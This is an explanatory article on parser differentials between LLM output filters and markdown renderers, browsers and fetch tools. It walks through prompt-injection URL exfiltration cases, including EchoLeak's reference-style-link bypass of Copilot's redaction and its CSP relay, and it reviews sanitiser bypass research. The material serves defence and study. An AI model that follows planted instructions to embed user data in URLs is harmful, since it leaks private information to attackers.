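# Parser differentials between LLM output filters and the programs that use the output

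## How text from a language model turns into a network request

A parser differential occurs when two programs parse the same text into different structures. In products built on large language models, one of these programs is usually an output filter, which inspects, removes or rewrites parts of the model's output before anything acts on it. The other is the consumer, the program that acts on the filtered output, such as a markdown renderer, a web browser or the HTTP client inside a page-fetching tool. If the filter treats a piece of text as ordinary prose but the browser treats it as an image to download, the filter lets the text through and the browser downloads the image.

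The problem is older than language models. Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* notes that the literature usually credits the idea to a study by Kaminsky and colleagues of X.509 certificates, the files that vouch for a website's identity, but it lists cases going back to a web-shop program in 2000. Researchers have since found differentials in HTTP, web addresses and PDF files. The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of types of software flaw, lists the general case as "Interpretation Conflict" (*CWE-436*). The entry locates the weakness mainly in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that allow or block traffic according to how they expect the far end to behave. An output filter is in the same position. The entry's parent category is called "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities" and, as that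 title implies, neither program needs to have a bug of its own.

### An answer with a picture in it

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant what a certain lighthouse looks like, and the model replies with some text and a photograph. The model produces only text, so it refers to the photograph in markdown, a notation for formatting plain text: an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets, then the image's web address in round brackets. A typical web product turns that line into a picture as follows.

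1. The output filter searches the text for images and links. A simple filter uses a regular expression, a search pattern that matches the expected arrangement of brackets; a more elaborate one runs a full markdown parser. It extracts the address, compares it with the product's rules, and either leaves the image alone or removes it.
2. A markdown parser reads what remains and builds a syntax tree, a structure with one node for each link, image, paragraph and so on. The lighthouse becomes an image node that holds an address and a description.
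3. A renderer writes the tree out as HTML, the language of web pages. The image node becomes an image element, with the address in one attribute and the description in another.
4. A sanitiser, which is an output filter for HTML, parses this fragment, keeps the elements and attributes it permits, removes the rest (scripts above all) and writes the result out as HTML again.
5. The browser parses the HTML once more, builds its own tree, comes to the image element, splits the address into its parts, looks up the machine and sends it a request.

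The lighthouse picture loads without the user clicking anything. By the time it appears, four programs have parsed its markup in two languages, markdown and HTML. At least two of them, the filter and the browser, have also parsed the image's URL, which has its own grammar. Some products filter only the markdown and some only the HTML, and a phone app may not use HTML at all.

### What an address carries

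The lighthouse address breaks down like this, from left to right:

| Part | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Names the protocol for the request |
| Userinfo | absent | Optional part before an @ sign, once used for a name and password |
| Host | `images.example` | Names the machine to contact |
| Port | absent | Selects a service on that machine; each scheme has a default |
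| Path | `/coast/lighthouse.png` | Names the item on that machine |
| Query | `width=600` | Follows a question mark and passes extra values to the server |
| Fragment | absent | Follows a hash sign; the browser keeps it and does not send it |

The host in a URL determines who receives the request. The path and query determine most of what the recipient learns from it, and they can hold any text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) starts from the fact that requesting a URL also sends that URL to the site, and sites commonly log the URLs they receive.

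URL exfiltration exploits this to leak private data by placing it in a web address that a program then requests. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, the assistant may have read a web page about the lighthouse where an attacker had planted a sentence for any model that might read it. If the model complies, its answer may contain an image URL that points to the attacker's host and includes the user's email address in the query. The image is well-formed markdown, and without a filter the pipeline treats it the same way it treated the photograph. The attacker then reads the email address in a server log.

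According to the developer Simon Willison (2023), a successful injection could for a long time make ChatGPT write an image reference to any host, with encoded data in the query. OpenAI first responded by adding a call that the ChatGPT front end used to check whether an image was "safe" before rendering it, rather than blocking all images from outside hosts, a choice Willison found a bit weird.

Images are the obvious way to trigger a request because browsers load them automatically, but an ordinary link can also trigger one without a click. Chat systems such as Slack and Discord fetch any address that appears in a message to show a title and preview picture, a feature called unfurling. A chatbot that posts a link into such a channel can therefore leak data before anybody clicks (Willison, 2024). The program that uses the output here is the chat system's preview fetcher, which whoever wrote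 the chatbot's filter may never have considered. Johann Rehberger, whose findings Willison was reporting, pointed out that an app can turn off previews for the messages it posts to Slack.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a mechanism the company built for cases in which an attacker persuades the agent despite training to ignore planted instructions. It is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. The product then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. This check works even if the attacker has fooled the model, provided that the checking code reads the address the same way as the code that makes the request.

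Most filters compare addresses with either an allowlist, which names everything the filter permits, or a denylist, which names everything it refuses. An allowlist of hosts is often practical for images in a chat window, since the product may need them from only a few servers.

A web product can also have the browser do some of the blocking through a Content Security Policy (CSP). This is a rule that a server sends with a web page to tell the browser which hosts the page may load resources from, with separate lists for images, scripts and so on. If the CSP permits only `images.example`, the browser refuses the stranger's image even if the filter and the sanitiser both let it through. The browser applies the rule to the same reading of the address that it would use for the request. A CSP does not stop a user from following a link, and it has no effect on requests made outside the browser.

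### When a server does the fetching

Many requests come from the product's server instead. Suppose the user now asks for the lighthouse's opening hours. The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments, here a fetching tool and a web address. A filter, often called a guard in this setting, inspects the address. An HTTP client on the server then parses it, looks up the host's IP address in the domain name system, connects, sends the request, may follow a redirect, and returns the page's text to the model. The model may then propose another address, which restarts the cycle. This route involves no markdown, sanitiser or CSP, and the user may see only the final summary.

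Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) show in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* that when a guard and the program that executes a tool call parse the same bytes differently, the guard can approve one call while the program runs another.

Fetching also gives planted instructions a way in. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) placed such instructions in the previews that agents automatically generate for web addresses. The tool that brings in the instructions can also send data out. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported such a leak through `web_fetch`, the page-fetching tool of Anthropic's assistant Claude, which exposed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by removing the tool's ability to follow links in the pages it had fetched. This fix restricts where an address may come from and does not depend on parsing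 the address correctly.

A server that fetches URLs on request is also at risk of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes the server send requests to a destination the outsider chooses. MITRE's *CWE-918* describes the weakness as a server that does not "sufficiently ensure that the request is being sent to the expected destination". A firewall that blocks the outsider will often let the company's own server through, so the request can reach administration panels, services that listen only on the local machine, or the metadata service from which a cloud server obtains information about itself. A fetching tool can be vulnerable to SSRF as well as to URL exfiltration, which sends private data out.

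MITRE marks the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology. Its examples include a language-model toolkit that fetched images from arbitrary addresses, which attackers used in April 2026 to probe for open ports, and a framework in which prompt injection could force the service to retrieve data from any address. MITRE recommends an allowlist for products that connect to a known set of machines. For products that must reach arbitrary sites, such as general research agents, it suggests a denylist of private network addresses and internal names. It rates this measure only "Moderate", noting that attackers can often bypass denylists but that nothing stronger may be available. A denylist is hard to rely on when parsers disagree, because the filter must recognise every spelling of a forbidden destination that the HTTP client accepts.

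### A formal definition

Let *s* be the text that the filter passes to the consumer. The filter builds a structure *F*(*s*) from it, and the consumer builds a structure *C*(*s*). Let *P* be the policy, a yes-or-no test on structures, such as "the host of every image is on the allowlist". The filter approves *s* when *P*(*F*(*s*)) is true, but the consumer acts on *C*(*s*), so the product requires *P*(*C*(*s*)) to be true.

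A parser differential exists wherever *F*(*s*) ≠ *C*(*s*). Many differentials do no harm. Write π(*x*) for the parts of a structure *x* that the policy depends on, which under the example policy means the set of image hosts. If π(*F*(*s*)) = π(*C*(*s*)), the policy gives the same verdict on both readings and the approval carries over, even if the two programs disagree about where a paragraph ends. If the two differ, the approval tells us nothing about *C*(*s*). The consumer may still do something innocent, but only by luck. The case an attacker looks for is a text *s* with

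*P*(*F*(*s*)) true and *P*(*C*(*s*)) false.

This can happen with the lighthouse policy in two ways. First, the filter may fail to find the image. Then π(*F*(*s*)) is the empty set, and "every image host is on the allowlist" is true because there are no images to test. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past a link filter in roughly this way. Second, both programs may find the image but disagree about its host, so that the filter tests a permitted host and the browser contacts another one. *Don't mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022), a post from the project behind the download tool curl, warns that drawing conclusions about an address with one parser and then passing the same address to a second parser invites strange behaviour and sometimes vulnerabilities.

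A product's policy determines which parts of an address the filter and the fetching program must interpret the same way. For a rule about hosts, that part is the host. OpenAI adopted a finer rule for automatic fetching, under which an agent may load an address without asking only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address on the public web. Such an address is much less likely to contain one user's secrets. Under this rule, π covers the path and query as well as the host, so a disagreement about any of them can matter.

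The definition draws on older work in formal language theory. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes a sender that encodes a message *M* with a function *E* and a receiver that decodes it with a function *D*. Problems arise when the decoded message differs from the original, or *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*. In one example, taken from the certificate research, a certificate authority received a website name containing a null character, which some programs treat as the end of a string. The authority read it as one long name belonging to the applicant. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character and accepted the certificate as proof that they had reached a well-known payment site.

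Sassaman and colleagues also classify differentials by order. Two readings of the same format give a differential of order zero, and each translation into another format along the way raises the order by one. The lighthouse picture involves a differential of order greater than zero. The browser finally acts on *C*(*s*) = *B*(*S*(*R*(*s*))), where *R* is the markdown parser and renderer, *S* the sanitiser and *B* the browser, so a filter that examines only the markdown has to predict the result of all three.

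Ali and Smith find that some of their cases fall outside their initial model, in which two parsers accept the same valid input and build different trees. In a 2022 flaw in the video-conferencing program Zoom, for example, both parsers accepted a malformed character that they should have rejected, and they divided it differently. This broader case is the normal one for language model output. Any sequence of characters is a valid markdown document, and browsers repair broken HTML instead of rejecting it, so *F* and *C* return some structure for whatever the model writes.

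A developer cannot, in general, prove that *F* and *C* agree. For grammars beyond the deterministic context-free class, no procedure can decide for every pair whether the two describe the same language. Sassaman and colleagues apply this result to intrusion detection systems, which watch the traffic to a vulnerable program. They observe that such a monitor helps only if it matches the target in at least the parts of input processing that attackers use, and conclude that adding one is not a viable solution. That seems too pessimistic for output filters, because a product's designers usually control both sides and need not prove two parsers equal. They can use one parser for both jobs or, as suggested on daniel.haxx.se, split the address once and pass the separate parts along. They can also have the filter write out new text from what it parsed, provided that the consumer reads that text back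 as the same structure.

### Three different failures

Even when *F* and *C* agree, an approval can fail in two other ways. They look much the same from outside because in each case the product's filter passed the text and a request went where it should not have gone.

A parser differential, in the strict sense, occurs when the filter and the program that uses the output parse the same text into different structures, and those structures differ in a part that the policy depends on.

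A check can come too late because chat products commonly display an answer while the model is still writing it. The browser may then request an image before the filter has finished checking the text that contains it. In that case the request has already been sent, even if both programs parse the image identically and the filter's verdict is correct. The nearest standard term is time-of-check time-of-use, which MITRE's *CWE-367* defines as checking a resource whose state can change between the check and the use. The term fits only loosely, because in CWE-367 the check comes first, while a browser can use a streamed answer before the filter has checked it.

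The remaining failure occurs when the filter and the consumer parse the same host, the host is on the allowlist, and the check happens in time, but the permitted machine then sends the request on to another address. OpenAI cites this as a reason why lists of trusted sites are not enough. Many legitimate sites support redirects, so a link can start on a trusted domain and immediately forward the visitor to another. Some permitted services also act as relays, fetching or redirecting to another address on request. On the server side, MITRE lists a language-model framework whose fetching component could be sent to local addresses by a crafted redirect header. No parser can determine the final destination of such a request from *s*, because it depends on how other machines respond.

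Parsing differences, late checks and redirects each need a different fix. Giving the filter the browser's own parser removes the parsing differences. To prevent late checks, the system has to hold text back until the filter has finished. For redirects, the fetching program has to check each new destination before it connects.

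## Markdown links that a filter does not recognise

The picture in the travel assistant's answer used the most common markdown form, which puts the address in round brackets after the description. Markdown has other forms that produce the same picture. A filter that looks only for the most common form leaves the others in the text, and the browser then loads whatever they point to.

John Gruber, with help from Aaron Swartz, released markdown in 2004 as a description of the syntax and a Perl script that converted it to HTML. The description left many cases open, and over the next decade programmers wrote dozens of implementations that handled those cases differently. MacFarlane's *CommonMark Spec* (2024) lists fourteen of these cases, including which address to use when a document defines the same link twice. MacFarlane points out that people often do not notice straight away that two programs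 disagree, because nothing in markdown is a syntax error. CommonMark is his attempt to define the language without ambiguity. Its roughly 650 examples pair markdown with the expected HTML and can be used to test any parser.

### Six ways to write a link

CommonMark has six ways to write a link. The examples in this table all lead to the same page.

| Form | Example | Where the address stands |
|---|---|---|
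| Inline | `[timetable](https://example.co/ferry)` | Directly after the link text |
| Full reference | `[timetable][ferry]` | In a separate definition of `ferry` |
| Collapsed reference | `[ferry][]` | In a separate definition of `ferry` |
| Shortcut reference | `[ferry]` | In a separate definition of `ferry` |
| Autolink | `<https://example.co/ferry>` | Between angle brackets, where it also serves as the link text |
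| Raw HTML | `<a href="https://example.co/ferry">timetable</a>` | In an HTML attribute |

The three reference-style forms work only if the document also contains a definition, which gives the label `ferry` an address:

```
[ferry]: https://example.co/ferry
```

An exclamation mark in front of an inline or reference-style link turns it into an image. Autolinks have no image version. Raw HTML has its own image element, which a CommonMark parser copies to the output unchanged.

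Even the inline form can vary considerably. A title in quotation marks can follow the address. The address can contain round brackets if they balance, and spaces if it is enclosed in angle brackets. The parser also decodes backslash escapes and HTML character codes inside an address, so the address it passes to the renderer may differ from the one in the text. An image that is also a link has two addresses, one for the image and one for the page it opens, and a filter has to check both.

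### How a parser finds the definition

A parser matches a link to a definition by normalising and comparing their labels. It removes the square brackets and applies Unicode case folding, which makes it ignore capitalisation, so `[Ferry]` matches the definition of `ferry`. It then trims spaces at both ends and reduces every run of spaces, tabs or line breaks inside the label to one space. If several definitions match, the parser uses the first one in the document.

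A link's definition can come before or after the link, with any amount of text in between. A definition inside a list or quotation still applies to the whole document, but one written inside a code block or in the middle of a paragraph does not count. The renderer produces no output for a valid definition, so the reader of the finished page never sees it.

Definitions can follow the links that use them because CommonMark's reference programs parse a document in two passes:

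1. The parser reads the lines in order and divides them into blocks such as paragraphs, lists and quotations. Along the way it collects every definition into a table of labels and addresses.
2. It goes through the text of each paragraph and heading, looking for links, emphasis and so on. When it comes to a bracketed label, it looks the label up in the finished table.

Reference-style links let writers keep long addresses out of their sentences, which suits Gruber's aim that a markdown document should be readable as plain text. But `[ferry]` could be a link or just a word in brackets, depending on whether the document defines an address for it elsewhere. A filter that examines one paragraph at a time cannot tell which it is, and neither can one that has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it.

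### Dialects that add more forms

Many products use an extended version of Markdown. GitHub (2019) defines its dialect, GitHub Flavored Markdown, as a strict superset of CommonMark. One of its extensions turns a web address without brackets into a link, whereas CommonMark leaves it as plain text.

Parsers can also disagree about footnotes. The guide to pulldown-cmark, a markdown parser for Rust, shows a footnote as a bracketed label that begins with a caret, with the note on a separate line that looks just like a link definition. A parser with the footnote extension enabled turns these two lines into a footnote, but one that follows plain CommonMark rules produces a link if the note is a single word, because it treats that word as the address.

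Older parsers differ over whether a space or line break can separate a link's text from its label. Gruber's description allowed this, but CommonMark does not. MacFarlane's example is two bracketed words on consecutive lines, each with its own definition. They form one link under Gruber's rule and two under CommonMark's, so the two rules yield different sets of addresses.

Some maths renderers can also produce links from their own notation. Snyk's *Same href, different syntax* (2026) treats maths rendering as a separate attack surface for this reason.

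### A pattern and a tree on the same text

Here are two sentences that link to the same page, one in the inline form and the other in the full reference form:

```
The ferry [timetable](https://example.co/ferry) is online.

The ferry [timetable][ferry] is online.

[ferry]: https://example.co/ferry
```

A developer who wants to find links might write this regular expression:

```
\[[^\]]*\]\([^)]*\)
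```

The filter's pattern matches text in square brackets followed immediately by text in round brackets. Suppose the product permits links only to its own pages, so the filter should remove both the inline link and the reference link. The pattern matches the inline link, and the filter replaces it with the plain word "timetable". The pattern doesn't match the reference link, because a second square bracket follows the link text, or the link's definition, because a colon follows the closing square bracket. The filter therefore leaves both of those lines unchanged.

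The filter now passes on the text *s*. The policy approves *s* because the filter's reading *F*(*s*) contains no links, but the renderer's reading *C*(*s*) contains a link to `example.co`.

A CommonMark parser builds this tree from the original text:

```
document
├─ paragraph
│  ├─ text "The ferry "
│  ├─ link, address "https://example.co/ferry"
│  │  └─ text "timetable"
│  └─ text " is online."
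└─ paragraph
   ├─ text "The ferry "
   ├─ link, address "https://example.co/ferry"
   │  └─ text "timetable"
   └─ text " is online."
```

The two paragraphs have identical branches because the parser has already looked up the label. The definition has no node of its own. An autolink would also appear as a link node.

A filter that works on this tree visits each node and compares the address of any link or image with the product's rules, so it does not matter which markdown syntax the model used. If an address fails, the filter replaces the node with its text and gives the changed tree to the renderer. The pulldown-cmark project includes a small, similar example program that removes every image from the parser's output instead of searching the markdown for exclamation marks.

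A developer could keep the regular expression and add others for the remaining forms. But to resolve a reference-style link, the filter would also need CommonMark's rules for matching labels, handling duplicate definitions, and telling a definition from a line of code. The developer would then have written a second markdown parser, which may interpret some links differently from the renderer's. A regular expression in the strict mathematical sense also cannot match balanced brackets nested to an unlimited depth.

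A filter's patterns can also match text that is not a link. Markdown treats text between backticks as code, so a link written there is displayed as plain text. A filter that ignores this rule would damage the examples whenever a coding assistant explained markdown.

Raw HTML is the main exception to the uniform tree. CommonMark recognises HTML tags but does not interpret them, so a link written in HTML appears in the tree as raw HTML instead of a link node. A tree filter has to remove such nodes, have the renderer display them as literal text, or leave them to a later HTML sanitiser. Some libraries also preserve more of the original notation. The mdast tree format, used by the JavaScript parser remark, has separate node types for reference-style links, reference-style images and definitions, which a filter for that format also has to handle.

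A filter gets most of the benefit by using the renderer's own parser, with the same version and extensions. This can be awkward because a chat product may filter on a server in one programming language and render in the browser in another. Two parsers that pass all the CommonMark tests should agree on where the links are, at least in the cases the tests cover. They can still write the same address differently, because CommonMark lets each renderer decide how to escape or normalise it. The application's settings also matter. With pulldown-cmark, for example, an application can supply addresses for link labels that have no definition, and those addresses don't appear in the model's text.

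### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. An outsider cannot query it but can send an employee an email, which Copilot may later retrieve as background for an answer. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, used such an email to leak data. Instructions in the email made Copilot put private data from its context into a web address in its answer. The email got past a Microsoft classifier meant to detect prompt injection, so the leak had to be stopped by defences on Copilot's output.

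Copilot had a redaction step that removed external links from the chat before the user could click them. It recognised inline markdown links but not full, collapsed or shortcut reference links, so external links written in those forms reached the user in working order.

At this stage the leak still required a click. The researchers then tried images and found that Copilot redacted inline images but again left reference-style ones in place. Because browsers load images automatically, the user now only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. The remaining barrier was the page's Content Security Policy, which the researchers bypassed through a relay on a permitted Microsoft host. That bypass is a separate failure from the misread markdown.

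Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the chain from public material but did not reproduce it. They describe the redaction step as code written for inline links, but acknowledge that Microsoft's filters are proprietary and that some of their own conclusions are inferences. It is therefore uncertain whether Microsoft used a regular expression, but one written for inline links would have behaved this way.

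A filter that recognised every markdown form would have stopped the clickable version of the leak, but it might not have stopped the image version. The image's final address pointed to a Microsoft host, and neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral establish whether the redaction step would have counted that host as external. If it treated the host as internal, the image would have got through however well the filter parsed markdown.

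Ravia called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, arguing that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or could leak only limited data. But Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. The markdown finding adds to those earlier cases, many of which involved products with no effective filter on links or images. Microsoft had a filter, but it failed because it covered only part of markdown's grammar.

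Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a number for it in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities on April 9, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a hotfix ready in April but held it back after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on June 11, the same day Goldman (2025) broke the story in Fortune with *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, thought nearly five months was on the "very high side" for such a repair.

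Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public accounts describe the change only in outline. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. Both measures restrict what the model reads. A model can write a reference-style link without having seen one in an email, so these measures alone would not fix the output filter, though Microsoft may well have fixed that too. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, a spokesperson also promised further layers of defence.

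Microsoft found no exploitation of the flaw outside the research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and it told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected. The catalogue entry that Lutra Security reproduces is consistent with this, as it rates the exploit "unproven". Outsiders can do little to check Microsoft's account, because the service runs on Microsoft's machines and Microsoft holds most of the relevant logs.

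The same entry gives EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft classified it under CWE-74, MITRE's category for injection into "output used by a downstream component". That category describes the whole attack reasonably well, but "Interpretation Conflict", MITRE's category for parser differentials, would fit the redaction failure more closely. Anyone who searches the catalogue for "Interpretation Conflict" will not find EchoLeak.

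### What vendors do about outside images

Two days after the disclosure, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described a stricter rule for its Gemini assistant, whose markdown sanitiser does not render images with external addresses. Google concluded that EchoLeak's image leak was "not applicable" to Gemini.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, by comparison, had permitted images from more than two dozen hosts and groups of hosts, one of which offered the relay. Refusing every external image leaves an attacker far fewer hosts. The sanitiser still has to recognise an image in whatever form the model writes it, and Google does not explain whether the sanitiser searches the text or works on a syntax tree. The form makes no difference if the renderer itself does the check.

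Google had treated automatic image loading as a security flaw before. In 2023 Johann Rehberger reported that an image in a model's answer could leak a conversation from Generative AI Studio, part of Google Cloud's Vertex AI. According to his Embrace The Red post *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, Google confirmed the problem within 22 minutes and later fixed it.

The security company Tenable tested Gemini from outside in 2025 and found behaviour that matched Google's description. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Gemini filtered image markdown and routed links through a google.com address. With these outputs restricted, Tenable's researchers turned to Gemini's tools as another way to get data out.

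Google is more permissive about links that need a click. It replaces addresses that its Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious with the words "suspicious link removed". This is a denylist, and a newly registered host may not be on it. The security company Checkmarx reported this to Google on October 5, 2025, as it describes in *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", adding that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug. A general assistant has to link to sites it has never encountered, so it is hard to see what rule about hosts could have satisfied Checkmarx without making Gemini much less useful.

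Later the same month, Checkmarx told Microsoft that its Copilot Chat would load an outside image whose address contained a secret from a developer's working environment. Microsoft replied on November 4 that this did not meet its definition of a vulnerability. It argued that the demonstration required several non-default actions by the user, did not work reliably in every environment, and involved warnings the user would have seen. It also said that developers review and trust the code they choose to run. Checkmarx countered that the agent only has to read an attacker's web page, but conceded that getting it to do so can be complicated. Neither side doubted that the image request took place, so the dispute is mostly about who bears the risk when a developer tool reads untrusted text.

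Microsoft patched EchoLeak and later SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through crafted web addresses, as summarised in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Its reply therefore does not mean that it tolerates such leaks as a general policy. OpenAI's crawler-based rule loads some outside images and blocks others.

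Google's own products differ as well. In November 2025 the company PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web page could make Gemini collect credentials from a user's workspace in Antigravity, Google's code editor, and send them out. Willison includes the case in a running list of such leaks, *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. A markdown sanitiser in the Gemini app does not protect an editor whose agent can make requests in other ways.

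By April 2026 Google managed how Workspace, its office suite, handled web addresses through a central policy engine. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists URL sanitisation among the "deterministic" defences, which engineers can change through configuration without retraining a model. Engineers can also use the same system to respond quickly to a new attack with a regular expression. Regular expressions are better suited to this than to finding every link in an answer, because they only have to match one known attack while Google prepares its models for the variants.

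## HTML that a sanitiser and a browser read differently

A CommonMark parser copies raw HTML to its output unchanged, so a product that allows HTML in a model's answers needs a sanitiser to clean it before display. Developers used sanitisers long before language models, mainly to prevent cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack in which someone gets a website to deliver a script to other people's browsers. The browser runs the script as part of the site, so the script can read whatever the user can read there and act as the user.

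A site that needs only plain text can encode the text instead of sanitising it, replacing each angle bracket with a character code that browsers display as a bracket but do not treat as part of a tag. Sanitising suits sites that keep some formatting, such as a chat product that displays tables, links and pictures.

### How the second tree comes to differ

A typical sanitiser and browser process an answer in four steps.

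1. The sanitiser parses the HTML text into a tree.
2. It goes through the tree and removes every element and attribute that its policy does not permit.
3. It serialises the cleaned tree, which means writing it out as HTML text again.
4. The browser parses that text into a second tree and displays it.

The sanitiser applies its policy to the tree it parses, but the browser acts on the tree it builds by parsing the sanitiser's output. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (Klein and Johns, 2024) describes several reasons why the two trees can differ.

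Browsers repair malformed HTML. Suppose the travel assistant writes a table of ferry times and puts a remark directly inside the table, outside any cell. HTML does not allow text there, so the browser moves the remark in front of the table. A sanitiser without this rule leaves the remark where it was, so its tree differs from the browser's. The simplest kind of parser, which outputs each tag as soon as it reads it, cannot make repairs like this because it would have to change earlier output. Browser makers cannot easily drop the repairs, since many websites depend on them.

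The meaning of characters in HTML also depends on where they appear. For example, a browser treats tags inside a page's `title` element as text. HTML can also contain SVG drawings and MathML formulas, which have their own parsing rules, and a parser has to switch rules at exactly the right tags. The `noscript` element holds fallback content for browsers without JavaScript, which a browser parses as text if JavaScript is on and as markup if it is off. A sanitiser on a server cannot check this setting, so it has to assume one or the other. It also cannot detect whether the browser will parse its output as a whole document or as a fragment of an existing page, which have different parsing rules.

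Serialising can also introduce a difference. When a coding assistant explains the tag for bold type, its HTML contains `&lt;b&gt;`, which the sanitiser's parser decodes to the text `<b>`. The sanitiser should encode the brackets again when it writes the tree out. If it does not, the browser reads `<b>` as a tag and shows the rest of the explanation in bold.

Mutation XSS is an attack that relies on such a change. Klein and Johns credit Heiderich and colleagues with popularising the idea in 2013. The name first covered changes within a single browser, which could occur when a page's script read part of the page back as text and reinserted it. *String Solving with Word Equations and Transducers* (2015) models these changes with transducers, abstract machines that turn one string into another. One represents the function that escapes a user's input, and another represents what the browser then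 does to the result. In one example, the escaping function leaves a malicious value unchanged, and the browser decodes it into markup that runs a script. Browser makers fixed the bugs behind the early attacks, and researchers now also use the term when a sanitiser does the first parse and a browser does the second.

Mutation XSS flaws can do damage beyond a web page. Sonar, a code-analysis company, demonstrated such a flaw in the note-taking program Joplin that let an attacker run arbitrary commands.

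### Testing sanitisers with 12 million fragments

*Parse Me Baby One More Time*, by Klein and Johns, measures how often server-side sanitisers parse HTML differently from browsers, and how often this lets a script through. It covers 11 popular sanitisers in five programming environments (JavaScript, Java, PHP, Ruby and .NET), all of which use an HTML parser instead of regular expressions. Klein puts their combined downloads at over a billion in his conference slides.

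The researchers picked out 47 elements with awkward parsing rules from the HTML specification. They then wrote MutaGen, a program that surrounds a short piece of script-running HTML with such elements in up to 25 random steps. MutaGen produced 12 million different fragments. Each sanitiser processed all of them in its default configuration and, if its settings allowed, in a relaxed one that permitted every element and attribute MutaGen used. If the output still contained the script call, the test system loaded it in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit (Safari's engine), both as a document and as a fragment. The run took two weeks on a 64-core server.

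Scripts got through nine of the 11 sanitisers. Six failed in their default configuration and three only in the relaxed one. Klein and Johns consider the relaxed results realistic because websites commonly adjust the defaults, and most of the bypasses needed only one or two extra permitted elements.

The table gives results for the nine sanitisers that were still maintained. It leaves out two abandoned packages built on Google's old Caja code, both of which failed.

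| Sanitiser | Similarity to Chrome's tree | Scripts run, default | Scripts run, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 19 | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify with a newer jsdom | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| JSoup | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
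| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | not tested |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

To calculate the similarity, the researchers listed the path from the root to every leaf in each tree. If *A* is the set of paths in the sanitiser's tree and *B* the set in the browser's, the score is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. It ranges from 0, for trees with no path in common, to 1, for identical trees.

The two sanitisers that let no attacks through, sanitize-html and loofah, scored only 0.39 and 0.22 for parsing accuracy. Both encoded all text when they wrote the tree out, so anything they had wrongly parsed as text remained text in the browser. Klein and Johns found 16 bypasses in the maintained sanitisers and estimate that consistently encoding text and attribute values would have prevented 14 of them. A sanitiser can evidently be safe even if it misparses its input, as long as the browser parses the output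 into the same tree the sanitiser wrote out, but it may delete or garble harmless content.

The 16 bypasses had the following causes.

| What the sanitiser got wrong | Bypasses |
|---|---|
| Elements whose content a browser treats as text | 4 |
| `noscript` content, which it parsed as markup | 4 |
| Comments with a malformed ending | 3 |
| The switch between HTML and SVG or MathML | 2 |
| CDATA sections, an XML notation for literal text | 1 |
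| Encoded text, which it decoded when writing out the tree | 1 |
| Elements missing from its configuration | 1 |

The last of these is an ordinary logic error, not a parser differential.

Of the 12 million fragments, 19,843 were harmless as MutaGen wrote them but ran a script after a sanitiser had processed them. A filter that rewrites its input therefore needs testing on harmless text too.

MutaGen produced HTML designed to be hard to parse, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary answer would get past a sanitiser. A markdown renderer that discards raw HTML writes well-formed markup from a small set of elements, so browsers have little to repair. The risk is higher in a product that passes the model's HTML through, or that draws diagrams in SVG and formulas in MathML.

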